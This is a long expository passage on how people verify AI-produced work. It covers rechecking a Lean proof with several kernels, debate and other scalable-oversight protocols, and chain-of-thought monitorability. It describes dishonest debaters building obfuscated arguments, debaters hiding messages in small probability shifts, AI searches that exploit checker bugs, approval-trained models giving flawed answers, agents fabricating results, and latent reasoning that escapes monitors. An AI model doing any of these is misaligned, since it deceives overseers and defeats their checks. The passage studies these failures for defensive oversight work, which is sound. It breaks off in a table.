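The first step is to compile the code by having Lean process every file and build the complete proofs. If this succeeds, no file is missing and no proof stops with an error. Large projects need a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to one with 96 cores and 500 GB. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because Xena warns that AI-generated code could in theory delete a user's files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. Dozens of other people soon reported the same.

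Code can compile even if parts of the proof are missing. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof, and responds only with a warning. The second step is therefore to have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on, however deep in the code it lies. The list reveals any `sorry` and any assumption that someone has added as an axiom. Sutherland found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms:

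- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Objects can be grouped so that related ones count as equal, as 1 and 13 do on a clock.
- The axiom of choice holds.

Checking a proof's list of axioms can expose a problem even when the proof looks finished. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a short false proof that compiled but had an extra axiom in its list.

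The list of axioms does not show whether the words in a theorem have their usual definitions. A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could define a different function and call it the zeta function, and the final theorem would look the same. An author could also slip an extra condition into the theorem itself, where it would not count as an axiom.

To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate challenge file, which imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements without proofs. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorems are exactly the statements in that file. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The exported challenge has 51,692 declarations (definitions, lemmas and so on), compared with almost 1.5 million for the whole proof,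 so a reader who wants to know what the theorems mean can ignore at least 96% of the material.

Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle tamper with the software that is checking it. The fourth step is to export the proof by writing out every definition and step as plain data, which cannot run anything. The export takes up 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. The people who independently compiled the code got the same export file, and so did a volunteer who, according to Maier, compiled it in a sandbox with no network connection, so the match cannot be due to a single faulty or compromised computer.

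Finally, several kernels check the proof. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before passing a proof to the kernel, which leaves the kernels as the only safeguard. Skipping those checks is legitimate, because only the kernel's check is supposed to matter, but it is a good reason to use more than one kernel.

| Kernel | Language | Result for the 17-million-line proof |
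|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted the export |

The con-ron result comes from the communities' certification, and the others come from Sutherland. At first, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition that the proof uses. A checker can give no verdict and still be sound. A newer version of con-leche then accepted the proof.

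The official kernel was much slower on the export because it uses only one thread. The certification of 21 November lists it among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier writes that its run on the export had not produced a result by the following morning. The kernel had already accepted every file separately, so the discrepancy concerns its second run.

A mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on different computers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that he started from the archive Alpöge had published, compiled it, listed the axioms, and ran the official kernel and nanoda. All four checks had passed by 21 November. He published his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he ran into.

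Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a far shorter version of the proof, rewritten with Claude. Its compact edition proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels: the five in the table and a version of the official kernel with extra protection against memory faults. All six accepted it within five hours. He could not use the sandbox on his cluster, but Sutherland got the same verdict with a sandbox.

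### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

Buzzard's fourth question, about bugs in the kernel, refers to a real failure. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying a certain rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, when the conjecture was still open, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

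Two unrelated bugs had to coincide for this to happen. The official kernel left out a check that nanoda made, and the old version of nanoda left out a different one. The disproof put its invalid step in a place that the official kernel did not check, and in a form that the old nanoda accepted. Someone had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in the official kernel, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught the error. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

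The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. An overseer who used both would have had no independent check on that part. The number of kernels matters less than how differently people wrote them.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle derives complicated kinds of definition outside its kernel, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that work cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

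Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, run with help from OpenAI, had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second kernel can help, although these mistakes were found in a deliberate search, not in a proof that anyone had relied on. Paulson's preference for a smaller kernel is sound advice for designers of proof assistants, but an overseer who receives a Lean proof has to work with existing kernels.

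The episode also changes how she should estimate the odds that both kernels are wrong. Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one in a million of the invalid proofs that people write by accident, and their faults are unrelated. About one in a trillion of those proofs would then be accepted by both. This calculation does not apply to an AI system that keeps searching until the kernels accept something. If the claim is false, any proof the search finds must exploit a fault, and a powerful enough search may find a proof that both kernels wrongly accept. This could happen even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

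So far the danger seems mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche*, a post of 3 December, that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs. An overseer can respond by using only current versions, choosing kernels that do not share code, and withholding at least one checker from the system that writes the proofs.

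### Proving that a checker is sound

Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a checker without such faults. He first tried to build one that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, which resembles translating every argument separately, but this was too slow for practical use. He then moved to con-leche, which has a single soundness proof for everything it accepts. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

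The soundness proof assigns each Lean statement a set that has a member if the statement is true and is empty if it is false. Every proof that con-leche accepts corresponds to a member of its statement's set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a false statement, because that statement's set has no members. The soundness proof adds no time to checking, because it is about the program and nobody has to repeat it for each theorem. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

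The soundness proof covers con-leche's method of checking, but not the compiler that turns the program into machine code or the software that handles very large numbers. A fault in either could still cause con-leche to accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler fault would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both checkers accept a false proof.

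The checking is also partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. If that proof exploited a bug in the kernel, con-leche might not be sound. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), points out that Claude was involved at every stage: it wrote the Riemann proof and con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. Rubinstein also ran checks with Claude Code. This would be worrying if the verdict depended on Claude's own reports. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, and Sutherland published the exported proof and his logs, so anyone who distrusts his account can rerun the kernels.

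Rechecking proofs may become harder as they grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If a billion lines took up as much space per line as Alpöge's proof, the export would be about 3.6 terabytes. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to such sizes, and that Lean needs a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

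### Whether a verdict is an appeal to authority

Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture exhausted its referees, values mathematics above all for its reliability. His October 2026 post addresses colleagues who are used to set theory and may distrust type theory, the kind of logic Lean is based on. Both theories date from the years after Russell found his paradox. The axioms of set theory prevent anyone from forming the paradoxical class, while type theory treats an attempt to write it down as a grammatical error. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. These translations are good evidence that Lean's logic can be trusted, but they don't protect against programming mistakes like the one in July.

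Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true but calls his own belief in them "basically an appeal to authority". He makes the argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), which appeared a week before the Riemann proof and concerns the 722 papers OpenAI had released in October. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until the argument compels agreement. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes the sceptic's part, but that mathematicians lose something if they leave it to a machine.

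One of his examples is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to refute it by picturing a line that meets a circle at three points will fail, and will be convinced. She can learn from a Lean certificate that the claim survived every objection, but she has not tried any of them herself. By Friedman's standard, she does not know the claim is true until she has studied it and convinced herself.

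Few mathematicians could meet this standard for everything they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) observes that nobody can personally verify every result that new work needs. Friedman is right that someone who has only read the communities' certification is relying on other people, but that person can check the verdict without sharing their expertise. According to Sutherland's instructions, anyone with about 50 GB of memory can rerun con-leche on the exported proof. The run took him less than four minutes on 64 threads. Geometers who doubted Severi's theorems had no comparable way to check them.

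Rerunning a checker would not answer the rest of Friedman's objection, because it would not explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians had already begun the separate task of finding an explanation.

### What still has to be trusted

An overseer who accepts the Riemann hypothesis on the strength of these checks is relying on four things:

- **The definitions.** Mathlib's zeta function and complex numbers must be the ones mathematicians mean.
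- **The axioms.** The set theory behind Lean must be free of contradictions.
- **The software and hardware.** The kernels must not all have accepted the same invalid step, and the tools that exported the proof and compared the statements must have worked.
- **The reports.** Unless she runs the checks herself, the people who ran them must have described the results correctly.

The set theory involved is ZFC, the usual axioms with the axiom of choice, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, sizes of infinity so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in this set theory.

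In general a consistent theory can still prove something false, but for the Riemann hypothesis consistency is enough. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about divisors. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of all the numbers that divide n is less than

1.781… × n × ln(ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number 5,040 itself breaks the limit, because its divisors add up to 19,344 and the formula gives about 19,237. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, some larger number would break the limit too, and a long enough calculation would confirm it. Set theory can reproduce any such calculation, so it would prove the hypothesis both true and false. If it is free of contradictions, this can't happen.

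An overseer who is unsure about Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can instead read Robin's inequality, which involves only divisors, logarithms and one constant. According to 新智元, Sutherland obtained a Lean proof of the inequality by combining Alpöge's proof with a separate formalization of Robin's result. Maier reports that this combined proof passed a full Comparator run.

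## Judging work that has no formal statement

The people who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could compare it with a statement that mathematicians had agreed on before the proof existed. The water company that asked an AI system for a reservoir plan has no such statement. It can specify a minimum water level exactly, but it also wants a plan that farmers will tolerate and that leaves a margin for unexpected events. Research findings, designs and advice usually have requirements that nobody can write down in full, so someone has to judge the work. Most proposed methods try to give the judge questions small enough to answer.

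### Debate by halving

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *debate*, a method that trains two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

The debaters can narrow a long dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose the company's AI system tests its reservoir plan against 114 years of hourly weather records, which takes about a million steps. One debater, Alice, says the reservoir ends the period with 52,000 megalitres. The other, Bob, says this is wrong.

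1. Alice states the level halfway through the period.
2. If Bob accepts that level, the mistake must be in the second half. If he disputes it, there must be a mistake in the first half.
3. They do the same with the half that contains the mistake.

Twenty halvings narrow a dispute over 1,048,576 steps to a single step, so the judge has to check only a claim such as "the reservoir held 61,200 megalitres, 4 flowed in and 7 flowed out, so it now holds 61,197". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute over a change to a large program. The dispute ends when the judge looks up which version of a library the company is running.

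Debate relies on the judge's grasp of the concepts in the last step, which here are volume and subtraction. It also relies on at least one debater arguing for the truth.

### Steps that the judge cannot evaluate

Halving shortens an argument but doesn't make its concepts familiar to the judge. Suppose the last step is "*q* was 0.68, so the dam was stable", where *q*, like the quantity in the power-cut program, corresponds to nothing the judge knows. Alice could argue that such a value means a dam is stable, but this argument might be much longer than the original, because the system learned to rely on *q* from thousands of past cases.

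In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano make the same point about human experts, who may trust a concept because of long experience with it. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more situations than those in which they could write out an argument for a layperson to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument can be short in a form an AI system can judge, but too long for the system to produce in a form a person can judge. Project LANA had this kind of trouble with Mochizuki's theory. Its members narrowed the dispute to one equation and still could not judge it.

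### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found several tricks that dishonest debaters could use, and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which has no access to the later debate.

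They found no remedy for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate. A dishonest debater can often build one. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number is not prime, but can't say which claim is wrong without knowing where the factors are. Splitting the claims into smaller ranges doesn't help.

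The honest debater can say only that each step of a flawed argument has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest critic can also say of a correct argument. Checking a few steps at random rarely finds a single error, so both arguments will probably look flawless to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example with primes to fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. But they could construct less obvious cases for all the physics questions they were studying. In these cases, a debater makes many supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Some of the claims will be false, and together they make the wrong answer easy to defend.

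The judge also can't reject an argument just for being long and fragile, because honest arguments can be too. Two honest arguments from the project each contained about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single claim. Barnes and Christiano report no success rates for the dishonest strategy, but they conclude that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough for debate to verify.

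### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as an answer to obfuscated arguments. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. A round goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
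4. The next round splits that claim in turn. In the last round, human judgment determines whether the claim is true.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so the whole claim is false but each part has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the part is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

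Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot profitably bet against, needing only moderately more computing than she does. The computing he needs rises exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice must use few parts.

When Alice's claim is true, she can count on winning only if she can correctly answer every smaller question her argument raises and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if just under a sixth of all the studies wrongly found that it works, correcting them would still leave a majority in favour of the drug.

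A number ρ measures how unstable an argument is. If each part changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Overturning the conclusion about the drug means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a claim has two parts that must both hold, ρ is 2. After d rounds of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where the stake in the last round is 1. For the million-step reservoir calculation, with 20 halvings and a ρ of 2, that reward is about one two-millionth, which would be very hard to detect in training. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long chains in which every step matters.

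The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it could exclude many good designs and proofs. The work is theoretical, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The protocol deals only with flaws that nobody can find, and the last question must still use concepts that the judge understands.

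### Calculations that include human judgments

Debate fails if both AI systems argue for false answers. Cryptographic proof systems avoid this risk because they let a weak computer check a long calculation by a powerful one it does not trust. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical results about these systems do not carry over directly to oversight, because they depend on knowing how each step of the calculation works. If a step is "ask an expert whether this restriction is fair to farmers", the checker can ask for the answer but can't see how the expert reaches it. Efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary calculations with such steps.

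If a verdict depends on a million human answers and changes when any one of them changes, a checker would have to ask nearly all the questions again. Guan and colleagues therefore consider only *robust* calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The result can then be wrong only if many answers are wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong answer.

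The method also uses the overseer's control over the computer that runs the AI system. The system first settles on an answer to every question that would otherwise go to a person. The overseer saves the system's state, asks for one of the answers, restores the saved state and asks for another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. The overseer compares the sampled answers with real human judgments, and checks the rest of the calculation by methods like the classical ones. The guarantee fails if a dishonest system can store information somewhere that the overseer does not reset.

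In the experiment, a small program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels replaced the human judge. The calculation was a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses, and the overseer needed to check only about 80 of them. Typically, at least 31% of the claimed guesses had to be false to change the result. The chance that 77 random checks would all miss the false guesses is less than one in two trillion.

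Guan and colleagues point out that the overseer could estimate the result of a simple majority vote from a similar sample without the AI system's help. They intend the method for calculations that process the answers further, but they have not yet tried it on those. Many safety questions are also not robust. The paper's opening example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of records to determine which laws a company has broken. If a single page can prove a violation, checking a small sample of pages could easily miss it.

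Rewinding requires an overseer who can answer each question and has accepted a rule for combining the answers. For the reservoir plan, someone would first have to decide how many unhappy farmers outweigh the benefit of a fuller reservoir.

### True statements with a second message

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence what the judge believes about other questions. Suppose a council asks whether an old bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is by pointing to rusted bolts, a weak original design or heavier traffic. If the debater also wants the council to blame the maintenance staff, it can choose to mention only the bolts. Its statements and the verdict would all be true, but the council may come away believing the staff are at fault, which nobody challenged.

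*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a similar example and analyses the problem in a mathematical model. In each round, the debater reports a probability, and a random draw with that probability determines the next step of the argument. Suppose the honest figure is always 50%. The debater could report 50.04% in every round to send one message and 49.96% to send another. In the simplest case of the model, these shifts are too small for an honest opponent to challenge and barely affect the verdict. But after a million rounds, someone who counted the outcomes could guess the message correctly about 79% of the time.

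Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a small bias that persists over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and prevents only the strategy they studied. Their theorems are about how much information the record of a debate carries, so they don't show how much that record would change a person's mind. The theorems do show that checking each statement for accuracy protects only the judge's answer to the question under debate. The judge must also notice what the choice of evidence suggests.

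### Answers that win approval

AI developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which depend on what the raters believe at the time. Suppose a model gives investment advice, and clients rate it long before they know how their investments turn out. They approve of 80% of its plain, sound answers and 90% of its polished but flawed ones. Training that rewards approval will then push the model towards the flawed answers, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

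Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings led people with limited time or expertise to overestimate how well the models answered questions and programmed.

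An overseer can hold back some evaluators for a final check, as with the secret weather patterns, but this helps only if those evaluators don't share the raters' blind spots.

Lang and Forré suggest reinterpreting the ratings. If the developer knows that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she wants the ball grasped, and the developer can reward real grasps. To do this in general, the developer needs a model of the concepts each evaluator uses and how she applies them to what she sees. They acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of those concepts. They show mathematically that a broader set of concepts is enough if it can express the evaluator's concepts and meets certain conditions, and they suggest taking such a set from the internal states of a large AI model. They have not tested this in practice.

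### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems whose answers they already knew. They alternated between two kinds of training:

- A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
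- A larger model, the *prover*, learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did.

The verifier had to look for subtle errors to catch the sneaky solutions, and the helpful solutions became clearer. People with limited time judged helpful solutions more accurately when they came from later in training, but judged later sneaky solutions less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. It was better at arithmetic, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate.

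They called the loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% after the game, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. They avoided the tax by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right alone and 56.9% with the translator. Kim and Lee's own version of the older game reached only 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

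Both methods substitute a small model's understanding for the overseer's. This worked in the 2024 experiment, which surprised the researchers, but the small model and the people all understood school arithmetic. It is much less clear whether it would work for a concept the verifier had learned and the overseer had not. Training also required an answer key, which a company doesn't have for its reservoir plan. A checkable solution also need not describe how the model found the answer. Kim and Lee's translator had to preserve only the final answer, so it could replace the solver's reasons with completely different ones.

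### Formalizing part of the task

Even an informal task usually has some requirements that one can state exactly. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, built a system that checks these for AI agents, which carry out errands such as booking travel. It works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions.
2. A program reads facts such as prices and dates from the record of what the agent did, and the language model answers the remaining questions.
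3. The system writes rules that combine these facts in Dafny, a language for programs that a computer can verify.
4. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the system rejects the booking. The formal rule requires only that the hotel not start before the day of arrival, so it would also accept a hotel from 17 March, which would leave the traveller without a room on the night of 16 March.

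Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over language models that judge the whole record directly. The gains were largest, at 24 to 31 percentage points, in a test of whether agents had fabricated their results, and were 5 to 12 points on complicated errands. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model detected deception by 72-billion-parameter models more than 90% of the time.

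These scores measure agreement with other AI systems, because three leading models decided by majority vote which verdicts were correct. According to Zhou and colleagues, most of the remaining errors came from the language model, which sometimes misunderstood the request or misread the record. The solver can't correct either kind of mistake. The method depends on the concepts the user put into the request and on how the language model interprets them. It could check the reservoir plan's minimum water level, but it couldn't check the plan against what farmers will tolerate until someone had expressed that as facts and rules.

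### Accepting what survives criticism

Developers measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep benchmarking models when people can no longer write hard enough questions or verify the answers. AI models write questions for one another, and an answer counts as correct if no other model successfully criticizes it. A critic can claim that the answer contains a specific error or that the question makes no sense.

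A critic can also claim *obscurity*, which means that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it with reasonable effort. If the judges agree, the answer loses even if it is right. This rule makes the model that wrote the answer responsible for explaining it. To keep the questions fair, a model that sets a question must also answer it, and its answer must survive criticism from all the other models.

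A panel of AI judges considers each criticism, and people decide if the judges disagree. These people need to understand only the disputed point, for example whether a counterexample contradicts a lemma. Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models and found that the scores were stable and correlated well with those from conventional benchmarks.

The method is more useful for ranking models than for approving a particular piece of work. A flawed answer counts as correct if no critic can find the flaw, so obfuscated arguments would pass unless a critic could show that they were too obscure. People also never see an error that the whole AI panel misses. Marro and colleagues add that the method does not suit subjective questions, where a critic has no specific error to point to.

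### Examining the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the staff responsible for it. The audit resembles a doctoral oral exam, and the staff may not use AI during it.

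The staff must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the team did the work. They must also know the main findings and their analysis well. Nobody has to explain how an AI model works internally beyond what the industry knows. Different people may answer for different parts, as long as someone understands each important one. If the team doesn't meet these requirements, it must stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases.

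Checking a sample takes much less work than examining everything, and staff who know that an auditor may question them have a reason to read what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning. An audit could reveal poor understanding even when the code works.

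An audit relies on concepts that the staff and the auditor already share. It tests the staff's understanding of the work, which is only indirect evidence that the work is right. Severi could presumably have answered detailed questions about his false theorem on nodes. The opposite problem arises when an AI system finds a design that is better for reasons nobody on the team can explain. Under the proposed rules, the team would have to stop using the design until someone understood it.

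## Reading the reasoning a model writes for itself

When nobody on a team can explain why a design made by an AI system works, the explanation may still be in the chain of thought the system wrote while making it. The chain of thought can also show whether the system solved the general problem or only adjusted its answer until it passed the sample cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for AI safety but warns that this opportunity may be fragile.

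A model's reasoning can gradually move away from the overseer's language. The model may mix languages, write notes too compressed to follow, use ordinary words with its own meanings, or reason in its internal states without writing anything.

### Mixed languages and private meanings

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers in a set format but did not reward clear writing. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the underlying model's training text, which was in many languages, especially English and Chinese.

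DeepSeek corrected this in its next model, R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company first trained R1 on readable examples, including some that R1-Zero had written and people had corrected. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. A chain of 200 words with 180 in English would score 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance. The reward measures language rather than clarity, so a meaningless paragraph in English would score 1.

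*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that making models reason only in Latin script or only in Chinese characters significantly improved their answers to questions written in other scripts. Mixed languages are among the easier obstacles for an overseer, because a bilingual colleague can translate them.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor AI readers could follow, then gave a clear answer. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to rely on the legible parts alone, so the illegible parts apparently helped it reach the answer. But when Jose sampled several chains for the same question, the less legible ones were no more accurate. Some of the illegible text may therefore be a by-product of training.

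A familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense is hard to notice because the sentence still seems to make sense. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) quotes reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that repeats words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" where their ordinary meanings do not fit. No known study has measured how often models do this. An overseer who suspects that a word is being used this way can replace it with a plain synonym and let the model continue from the edited text. If the answers change, the synonym has lost something that the model was using.

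### Reasoning without writing

A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers before it produces each word. The number of layers limits how many calculation steps it can do in sequence. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, where the model writes an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step.

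Models can now do much more without the scratchpad. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model takes. Because these results are for mathematics, the water company can't use them to judge how much of a reservoir plan a model could work out this way.

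In OpenAI's November study, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues traced this ability partly to more accurate prediction, measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Some architectural changes also helped models do more without writing out their reasoning. Developers work to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the connection and asks every leading company to publish both measures for its models.

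### How Coconut replaces words with numbers

Researchers have also built models that are meant to reason without words. An early and influential design is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An ordinary language model writes like this:

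1. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through its layers.
2. The last layer produces a list of numbers, the final state h.
3. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix to get a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and picks a word.
4. It looks up the list of numbers that stands for this word, adds it to the input and starts again.

In latent mode, Coconut skips step 3 and feeds h itself back as the next input. A marker after the question switches this mode on. After a fixed number of rounds, a second marker switches it off, and the model writes its answer in words.

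A model can pass on far more information if it doesn't have to choose a word. Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary items conveys at most 16 bits. In the smallest GPT-2, the vector h has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. Nobody knows how much of this space a model uses.

The model learns in stages to do latent reasoning from written reasoning. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 10. The written solution is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 10 = 26".

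- At first, the model trains on the whole solution.
- In the next stage, two latent states replace "3 × 12 = 36", and the model has to write the rest.
- Then four latent states replace both steps, and the model writes only the answer, 26.

Training scores only the remaining words, so the first two states need not represent 36 or anything else a person would recognise as a step.

| Training method | School arithmetic (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
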